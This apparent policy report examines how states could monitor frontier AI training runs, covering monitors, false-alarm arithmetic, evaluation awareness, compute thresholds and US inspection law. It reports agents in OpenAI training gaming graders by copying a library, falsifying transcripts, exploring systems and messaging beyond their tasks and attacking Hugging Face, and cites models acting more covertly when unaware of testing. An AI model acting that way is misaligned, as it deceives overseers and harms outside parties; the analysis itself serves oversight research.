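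Faulty graders may be worse, because they reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and received a high score, so training made such copying more likely. A reviewer might have spotted the fault beforehand, but the scale of OpenAI's training makes it difficult to ensure that every task works as intended. OpenAI also often wants its models to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish cheating from ingenuity.

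Tasks and rewards are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit into a few sentences, such as the details of a training method. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. It has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements to protect a method.

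Transcripts show what the model did with its tasks. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed millions of past rollouts and found that cheating had increased over the training runs behind the experimental model. In one of these runs, agents also became more likely to explore parts of the computer system unrelated to their task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as messages that shared data, rose sharply, so counting messages alone would have missed the change. OpenAI could see these trends in August because it had kept the rollouts and by then knew what to look for.

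Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they act, which can reveal intentions that their actions would hide. OpenAI found that agents in the July tests were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders. The company says the system it now uses to scan reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company is making this claim about a case it already understood, and its staff had let the tests continue after a real alert in June. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that staff must now pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

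A model's reasoning is reliable evidence only as long as the model has not learned to disguise it. Fortune notes that research, including work by Anthropic's scientists, has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to lie in their reasoning.

A developer can also spoil this evidence by accident. If engineers see alarming reasoning, they may add training examples with nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but Apollo warns that after enough repetitions it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to sound harmless. Apollo therefore wants developers to record each warning sign and what they changed in response, and thinks companies could share this record more easily than their training data.

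Written reasoning is commercially valuable because a competitor with enough of it could train a model to imitate the original. This value already limits what the public can see. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others.

### Activations and security logs

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, can sometimes reveal that it has detected something that doesn't appear in its written output. Researchers give the model contrasting sets of prompts, such as prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like ordinary work. They then train a probe, a small program, to tell the resulting activations apart.

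Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites results that Anthropic obtained with probes and a related method on its model Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, while in 6.5%, its activations showed signs of this that it did not put in writing. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed most of these signs. But a probe can also be wrong, and it is difficult to measure how often, because the model wrote nothing to check the result against. Evaluators also need much deeper access to use these methods than to run an ordinary test through an API.

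Security logs record which machines and accounts connected to which others, and people can interpret them without a theory of how the model thinks. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from OpenAI's monitoring of its computer systems. Logs give little advance warning, because an agent has to act before there is anything to record. They are also of little use for detecting dangers that involve no unusual computer activity, such as a model's growing skill in biology.

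### The false-alarm problem

An automated monitor that is usually right can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose that a run produces a million transcripts, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

Correct flags: 0.9 × 100 = 90

False alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged transcripts are harmful, or about one in 112. These figures are invented, but the share is also small whenever the behaviour being monitored is rare.

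Someone then has to read the transcripts that the monitor flagged. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about 42 working weeks. Ten minutes may be far too little, because METR found that transcripts from the July incident often ran to many millions of tokens. A person reading at an ordinary speed needs about 50 hours for one million tokens. If each flagged transcript were that long, reading them all would take about 250 people a full year.

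False alarms also lead a monitoring body to read other material, because a transcript rarely contains enough context to explain what happened. If an agent opened a file outside its task, the reader has to find out whether an engineer had allowed it, which may mean reading the instructions, other transcripts and the team's messages. The body would make such inquiries into 111 harmless transcripts for every harmful one. In internal deployment, many of those inquiries would involve reading the work of employees who had done nothing wrong.

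The body also has to consider the ten harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. Suppose that a more sensitive setting catches 99 of the 100 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces 50,094 flags, so finding nine more harmful transcripts means reading about 40,000 more. If a safer model produced only ten harmful transcripts, the original monitor would still flag about 10,000, of which nine would be harmful. A body that finds so little may decide that it has to look harder, and it can't tell from the results when to stop.

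Adding a second monitor can reduce the number of transcripts left to read. If it has the same error rates as the first and checks only the flagged transcripts, about 181 remain flagged, of which 81 are harmful. But this assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and AI models with similar training may well make the same ones.

Harmful transcripts also tend to come in groups. With about 700 agents in one attack, a monitor that recognised the behaviour at all would almost certainly have caught some of them, and investigators would have found the others through the message board. That is a good reason to open records in stages. Reviewers could start with the flagged transcript and ask for employees' messages only when the transcript gives them a specific reason.

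### Using AI to read the records

AI models already do much of the transcript reading. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. They estimate they spent about $400,000 in computing credits and say a similar investigation would have been impossible in that time without AI.

The agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check.

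GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model had misrepresented the transcripts but could not rule this out. A monitoring body could use another developer's model instead, although a company may not want to show its transcripts to a competitor's system.

The records may be false as well. METR estimates that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts to show a different command from the one they had run. Every case METR found was small and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different records, but they are hard to reconcile from the published accounts. It would be prudent to keep separate logs that agents cannot reach and compare them with the transcripts.

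### Dangers that fit no category

OpenAI was already testing for hacking skill, which ExploitGym measures, when the Hugging Face attack happened. What surprised the company was that the agents attacked a real company and did so together. Someone looking for hacking has a fair chance of noticing an unexpected form of it. But if a danger falls outside every category, no one has defined what the monitor should treat as harmful, so there is no way to tell whether it catches 90% of cases or none.

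Developers give this second problem little attention in their policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, and some companies may do more than they have promised.

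In an open-ended search, reviewers look for problems without a list of what to check. They can read transcripts at random, question checkpoints about anything odd, or ask engineers what has surprised them lately. They can also use software to group similar transcripts, then examine the groups nobody can explain.

For example, a person who came across a few of the notes on the message board could tell that the agents were doing something unintended, even without a rule against it. Once someone has described such a pattern, software can look for it in old rollouts and in new runs. Open-ended search is most useful when it turns an unknown risk into a known one, which is another reason to keep the rollouts.

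Reading transcripts at random is a poor way to find rare events. A random sample of 1,000 from the million in the earlier example would have less than a 10% chance of including any of the 100 harmful ones. Software that looks for unusual behaviour can check every transcript, but only for the features that somebody chose to measure. It may also miss a habit that spreads slowly, because the habit is no longer unusual by the end of the run.

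Searching for problems also gives little idea of how many remain. Two teams working separately can make a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds ten problems, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's problems. If it also found 40% of all problems, there are about 20 in total, and about six remain undiscovered. But the estimate covers only the sort of problem the teams can recognise, so it leaves out any danger that looks to them like good work.

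### Models that recognise a test

Every test relies on the model behaving much as it would elsewhere. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports rates of 1–2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show how much awareness grew within a single training run, but repeating the same test on successive checkpoints could.

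A model's awareness that it may be in a test also affects its behaviour. In a joint project, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would therefore have tended to make o3 look safer than it was. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its capabilities.

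Continuous monitoring has an advantage here because it also covers a model's behavior in ordinary training and internal work. But a model can learn that it is being observed there too. According to METR, the agents in July wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts, and they worked hard to find ways to alter the transcripts. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

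### The weakness of evaluation science

Even a model that hides nothing is hard to assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave outside it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results vary more for systems of several agents than for single models. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, a test of one agent would not have shown what 700 could do together.

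Evaluators often have too little time as well. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model but received four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. Access during training would help, since evaluators could test checkpoints without delaying a release.

However, more time will not produce agreement on methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and lists unresolved problems at every stage, from identifying a risk to deciding whether it is acceptable.

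Evaluations can still be informative. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. That conclusion applies only to current models, and each new training run may change it.

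## Which developers and training runs the law reaches

Before a state can have new models tested, it has to find out which training runs are under way. It cannot investigate every run and does not need to, because most are small and harmless. Laws therefore use a trigger, which is a fact about a model or its developer that makes legal duties apply. The main triggers legislators have chosen are the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured abilities, the developer's revenue, and a serious incident.

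### Counting computation

Computation is the most common trigger. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU AI Act draws its line at 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 and the main federal bill in the United States use 10²⁶, ten times as much. Engineers estimate the computation for pretraining as

6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. For each token, every weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the weights. With 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, the total is

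6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This run would be over the European threshold but under the American one.

A developer has to reserve computers and gather text before training starts, so it knows how much of each it will use, and a state can ask for notice in advance. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a trigger based on abilities and risks would be more direct. But people often learn what a model can do only after its training has finished, when it may already have done harm or fallen into the wrong hands. A high threshold also exempts most of the industry. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

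Thresholds go out of date because developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a developer could in three years use 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. That training run would fall far below the American threshold.

Under the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but could only raise it. That would help if ordinary companies began to train above 10²⁶ FLOP without much danger, but not if dangerous models began to appear below that level.

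Reinforcement learning makes it harder to count the computation used for training. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators had relied too heavily on pretraining as the source of progress. The EU threshold refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, and Caputo thought this wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover the new reasoning models. Developers still pretrain models, as Anthropic's plans for January show, but they now also do very large reinforcement learning runs.

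The FRONTIER Act expressly includes reinforcement learning, which is a clear improvement, but a developer near the threshold might still dispute the total. Suppose the model in the earlier example generates another 15 trillion tokens of rollouts. Training on them takes a further 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to 9 × 10²⁵. Generating them, at two operations per weight for each token, takes another 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the model is over the threshold only if the developer counts this too. The bill's wording probably covers both training and generation, but the developer would have good reason to argue otherwise.

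No training threshold counts the computation used to run a model after training. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A user who can recognise a correct answer therefore gets a much more capable system from the same weights. Reasoning models also use more computation to work through a single answer. A state could also measure the computation used to run a model, but the developer does not know that figure before training starts, and an outside customer may increase it.

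A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. The law already covers a company that trained both models, but it might not cover a competitor that collected the large model's outputs through an API.

### Abilities, revenue and incidents

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model because of its abilities, even if its training stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. This can catch an unusually efficient model, but only if somebody tests it. Caputo doubted that the Commission's AI Office had the staff to examine every general-purpose model, and suspected that in practice regulators were relying on knowing which few companies were leading. Designating models by ability also gives developers a reason to choose easy tests, and a model may do badly on purpose.

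Revenue tests keep the heaviest duties away from companies that could not afford them. The FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending, measured over three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50m and has spent at least $1bn on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5bn and has spent at least $10bn. A laboratory that raised $20bn from investors, spent $12bn on training and sold nothing would be in neither group. It would still have to report incidents but would not need an outside assessor, even though its models could be as dangerous as any other developer's.

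An incident is the easiest trigger to justify but the least useful for prevention. Sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, another bill before the House, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill's definitions would not cover that attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The attack involved a system that was not offered to third parties, and it happened during structured testing.

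Incident reports also depend on the developer noticing the incident. The attack was already in the news by the time OpenAI recognised its part in it, so even an immediate report to the state would have come after the news coverage.

A training-compute threshold is still the best first trigger, because the state can apply it before training begins. If the state can also designate models by their abilities, it can cover some that the threshold misses. Revenue is more useful for deciding how much work to require of a developer than for deciding whether its models need attention.

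### The EU AI Act

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk, meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. Since developers plan their computation, notice should often arrive before training ends. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

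Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint experts to do so, if that information is not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The evaluation can use an API or deeper access, including to source code. Article 93 lets the Commission require safeguards and restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made requests for information that month.

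The Act is weaker before a model's release because it generally excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts the model on the market, although the duty to notify can arise during training. The Commission might therefore have struggled to examine the experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face agents, even if the model's training had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, must also ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note.

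### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with revenue above $500m in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Normally every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries can give California some warning about a model before release, but developers carry out the assessments and write the summaries themselves.

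Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so loss of control would not by itself have made it reportable. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1m per violation, but the current suit against OpenAI relies on older laws.

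New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones.

Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring yearly outside audits from 2028, too late to affect any training run that finishes in 2026 or 2027. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer's published framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

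California legislators have also considered who should do such work. As first drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, which would have given those developers a defence against some lawsuits. This plan is open to Shavell's objection that an overseer can examine only part of what a firm does. AB 1405, as first drafted, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. This more modest proposal would make it easier to find out who is auditing whom.

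Utah's HB 286 would have applied to developers using more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, with the heaviest duties for those earning at least $500m a year. It passed a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### Federal rules, past and proposed

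The federal government also briefly required AI companies to report on their training. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report ongoing and planned training above 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected it from attack, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports every quarter, but it had not adopted the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

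In June 2026 Trump signed an order on federal reviews of frontier models, which Fortune (2026) described as a voluntary collaboration with developers. The order allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in a draft, according to PPC Land.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill introduced on 23 July 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would impose binding duties on frontier developers. All of them would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would also have to send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and hire an auditor each year.

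Very large developers would have to hire a licensed private assessor to examine their safety work continually. The assessor could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and would report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The department could order an extra assessment when it needed one to check earlier findings or follow a significant change in risk. A developer that refused access could owe $1m a day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development in an emergency.

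The FRONTIER Act comes closer to continuous monitoring than any of the other texts, but it fits unknown risks poorly. It defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material". The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn in property damage, and it must come from certain causes, such as help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that evades control. The assessor would have access to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for judging such risks. A developer could therefore withhold records about a strange pattern by arguing that nobody could foresee a catastrophe from it. The assessor could fairly reply that the bill also requires a new report within seven days if emerging abilities undermine an earlier finding. It would be better to give assessors an explicit right to investigate surprises.

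The bill remains in committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but that the full text had not appeared ten days later. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers after winning them in November.

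The main change concerns state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That would also prevent a state from requiring access to weights or training data for an audit of catastrophic risk. Trahan's outline would let more protective state laws stand.

Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, wants a single national standard because he thinks conflicting rules burden smaller businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both arguments have some merit for training runs. If several states inspected the same company's secrets, the cost and the risk of leaks would multiply. But nobody yet knows which form of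 access works best, and a federal ban on state rules would prevent states from finding out.

### The White House Accord

Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment both during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

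The promise covers training, which most of the statutes barely touch, but nobody can enforce it directly because no statute or penalty supports it. Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the promise neither appoints a common government auditor nor sets a single method of testing. A company can therefore choose its own auditor and has a large say in what counts as adequate monitoring. The signatories accepted that the measures might one day become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

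The accord may still have some indirect legal effect. A signatory that neglected the monitoring it promised might face a deception claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. But the accord's terms are so general that a breach would be hard to prove.

### Access to a run in progress

None of these laws now gives a state live or standing access to a training run. The EU comes closest, because the Commission can demand information and evaluate a model. But it has to make a request each time and may have trouble reaching a model that is still in development. California receives summaries and incident reports. Illinois will rely on a private auditor, and New York's law will add faster reports but won't place anyone inside the company.

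The FRONTIER Act would give a private assessor standing access. The government would receive the assessor's reports and could ask for the material behind them. An American law that put government officials inside the company would also have to respect the constitutional limits on searches.

### From notice to approval

Belfield proposes adding duties in steps as models become more capable. At first, a developer would only have to tell the government that it planned a frontier run. Later, it would also have to submit a risk assessment before starting. This could be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of nuclear power stations already have to provide one. The developer would describe the abilities and risks it expected, its security and its testing plans, and independent assessors could comment. Eventually, the developer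 might need approval, as is required for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. The run would then go ahead only if the regulator was satisfied that the risks were low enough.

Giving notice takes a developer little effort, and it gives a monitoring body time to arrange access before the first rollouts exist. A risk assessment takes more work, but Belfield points out that developers already do much of this work before committing so much money. The assessment would also help with unknown risks, though Belfield does not stress this. If a developer has written down what it expects a model to be able to do, evaluators have a reason to look more closely when the model departs far from that forecast.

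Requiring approval before a training run is harder to defend. No developer can prove that a run is free of dangers that nobody has identified. A regulator that demanded such proof would have to refuse every run, and one that didn't would approve runs after checking only for known dangers. Most of the useful evidence appears once training is under way. A rocket launch can be approved in advance as a single event, but a developer may continue reinforcement learning for months and change the tasks as it goes. The developer would need fresh approval for each important change, or the original approval would soon no longer match the training being done.

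Licensing would also give officials power they could misuse. A government could delay a licence for a company that had criticised it, or ask for favours in return for a quick decision. Large companies can withstand a long wait more easily than new competitors, so licensing might concentrate the technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. After an accident, a licensed developer could argue that the state had accepted the risk.

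Supporters of licensing can reply that some harm may be impossible to undo, so the state should be able to stop a dangerous run before it starts. This argument would be strong if assessors could reliably tell a dangerous run from a safe one in advance, but evaluation science is weak, so it is doubtful that they can. For now, compulsory notice, a risk assessment and a power to pause a run on new evidence would bring much of the benefit without requiring officials to predict what a model will become.

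Belfield's scheme also assumes that computing power will remain the main source of progress. If developers could reach the frontier with far less of it, the state would have trouble identifying which developers to ask for notice, let alone which to license.

| Instrument | Trigger | Information due | Timing | Sanction or consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Notice of the model; incident reports; documents and model access on request | Notice within two weeks | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; restriction or recall |
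| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500m in revenue | Safety framework; summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports | Summaries normally every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework; incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1m, then $3m for later violations |
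| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developer | Safety framework; outside audit | Audits yearly from 2028 | An audit finding of non-compliance |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Planned and ongoing training; security; test results | Ongoing; quarterly under a proposed rule | None since January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties by revenue and spending | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; audits; assessors' reports | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries normally every three months; assessors' reports at least every six months | Up to $1m per violation per day; up to $10m per day for defying an emergency order |
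| White House Accord | A company's signature | Reports to the company's own board | No fixed reporting schedule | None |

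## Legal limits on inspection without suspicion

A law that put government officials inside a frontier developer would probably be challenged in court. In the United States, the developer would rely first on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant to search private property, and a judge must first find probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime there. An inspector looking for unknown risks has no such reason. Courts have nevertheless allowed inspections of homes, mines and junkyards whose owners were not suspected of wrongdoing, but they have usually required limits on inspectors' freedom to choose whom to inspect, when and how thoroughly.

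### From housing inspectors to junkyards

The Supreme Court set out the basic rule in two cases in June 1967. In *Camara v. Municipal Court*, San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant for refusing to admit a housing inspector who had no warrant. The Court held that the tenant could insist on a warrant, but it made such warrants much easier to get. An inspector could obtain one without evidence of a problem in a particular home, as long as the inspection followed reasonable standards for the whole area, based for instance on the age of the buildings or the time since the last visit. *See v. City of Seattle* extended the rule to a locked commercial warehouse. Lawyers call these inspections administrative searches.

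A warrant for a whole area looks uncomfortably like the general warrants of the 18th century, which let officials search almost anywhere. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Administrative Searches* makes this criticism but adds that a judge must still issue the warrant. The judge can check that the inspector chose the building by a rule and not out of spite.

The workplace safety law that Congress passed in 1970 let inspectors search any covered employer's work areas for hazards without a warrant. An Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned an inspector away, and in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, although a neutral plan for selecting businesses would be enough to justify one.

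The U.S. Supreme Court has made an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, whose owners know that inspections come with the business. It began with liquor and firearms dealers. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981) the Court added mining, because the industry was among the most hazardous in the country and a warrant might give owners time to hide violations. The mine safety statute required at least four inspections a year of each underground mine and two of each surface mine. If an owner refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in, and the government had to ask a federal court for an order, where the owner could object.

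The leading case on the exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers walked into Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he took cars apart and sold the pieces. He had neither the licence nor the records that state law required. The officers copied down identification numbers, found that some of the vehicles were stolen and arrested him. The Court upheld the search by six votes to three and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

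1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The inspection programme must be certain and regular enough to replace a warrant. The statute must tell owners what inspectors may examine, and it must limit the inspectors' discretion in time, place and scope.

The Court applied these conditions leniently. The trial record did not show why the police had picked Burger's yard that day, and the statute set no limit on how often they could return.

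### The right to object first

The U.S. Supreme Court gave inspectors less latitude in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand. An operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck the rule down, five votes to four, because it gave operators no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they risked a penalty. Even if police had searched a hotel ten times a day for three months and found nothing, the operator would still have had to obey or face arrest.

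This requirement, called precompliance review, is easy to meet. An officer can issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without suspecting any violation. A judge or an administrative official becomes involved only if the owner objects. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing. An inspector who needs surprise can seek a warrant without telling the owner. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that a quick look at a guest register was reasonable without precompliance review, because criminals often used motels.

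The majority also said the Court had recognised only four industries as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It excluded hotels because they are not intrinsically dangerous. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, the law professor Rory Little thought the Court appeared to be restricting its earlier doctrine. A developer would cite *Patel* to challenge an inspection law, which the agency would defend by citing *Burger*.

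### Is frontier AI closely regulated?

Suppose Congress passed a law, with no other provisions, that let a federal safety agency examine the training logs and question the staff of any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at any time. A developer that refused would owe $1m a day. This law would have the same defect as the Los Angeles ordinance, because a developer would owe money as soon as it refused, with no neutral review of the demand. To defend the law, the agency would have to show that frontier AI is a closely regulated industry and that the law meets the conditions in *Burger*.

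The industry's newness would not by itself rule out inspection without a warrant. In *Dewey* the Court reasoned that if age were the only test, officials could never inspect a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power without a warrant, a result it called absurd. *Burger* repeated the point. The agency could add that the companies could not claim to be surprised by an inspection, because California already requires safety frameworks and incident reports, New York and Illinois have passed laws of their own, and the computation threshold confines the law to a few very large companies.

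The developer can fairly reply that nuclear power was under detailed federal licensing, while American AI law consists mostly of duties to publish and report, the oldest of them in force since January 2026. The inspection law itself cannot count as evidence of close regulation either, an argument Justice Brennan, dissenting in *Burger*, called "obvious bootstrapping". In *Patel* the Court also looked for a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" in the business itself. An agency that justifies monitoring by saying that nobody knows what the dangers are will find it harder to show that the risk is clear. It would do better to rely on dangers that have already appeared, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and to defend the search for unknown ones as part of the same task.

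Lower courts have gone beyond the list of four closely regulated industries. In *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that California's massage industry was closely regulated. In 2024, the Tenth Circuit was more careful with a Kansas law that required owners of animal businesses to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. It sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the relevant factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the regulation is and whether other jurisdictions have similar schemes. Frontier AI has no history of warrantless inspections and is only moderately regulated, though more states are passing laws.

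A court applying today's law would more likely than not find that frontier AI falls outside the exception for closely regulated industries. A few years under a detailed federal statute could change that. State agencies face a further obstacle, because state constitutions can give businesses more protection than the federal Constitution does. In 1992 New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's constitution.

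### Can continuous access replace a warrant?

The closest precedent for continuous monitoring is a 2022 interstate rule on tracking lobster boats. It covers federally permitted boats in ten East Coast states, according to Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026). Each boat must carry a tracking device. Courthouse News reports that the device sends the boat's position every minute at sea and every six hours in dock, and that the crew cannot switch it off. Lobsterman Frank Thompson and four others sued Maine over the rule.

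The lobsterman lost in November 2025, when the First Circuit found in *Thompson v. Wilson* that all three *Burger* conditions were met. *Dismissal Of Lobsterman's Constitutional Challenge To Maine Tracking Rule Upheld* (2025), a legal news report from Mealey's, explains that the court thought notice and narrowly tailored data collection were an adequate substitute for a warrant. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, according to the Associated Press report *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, but such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's ruling.

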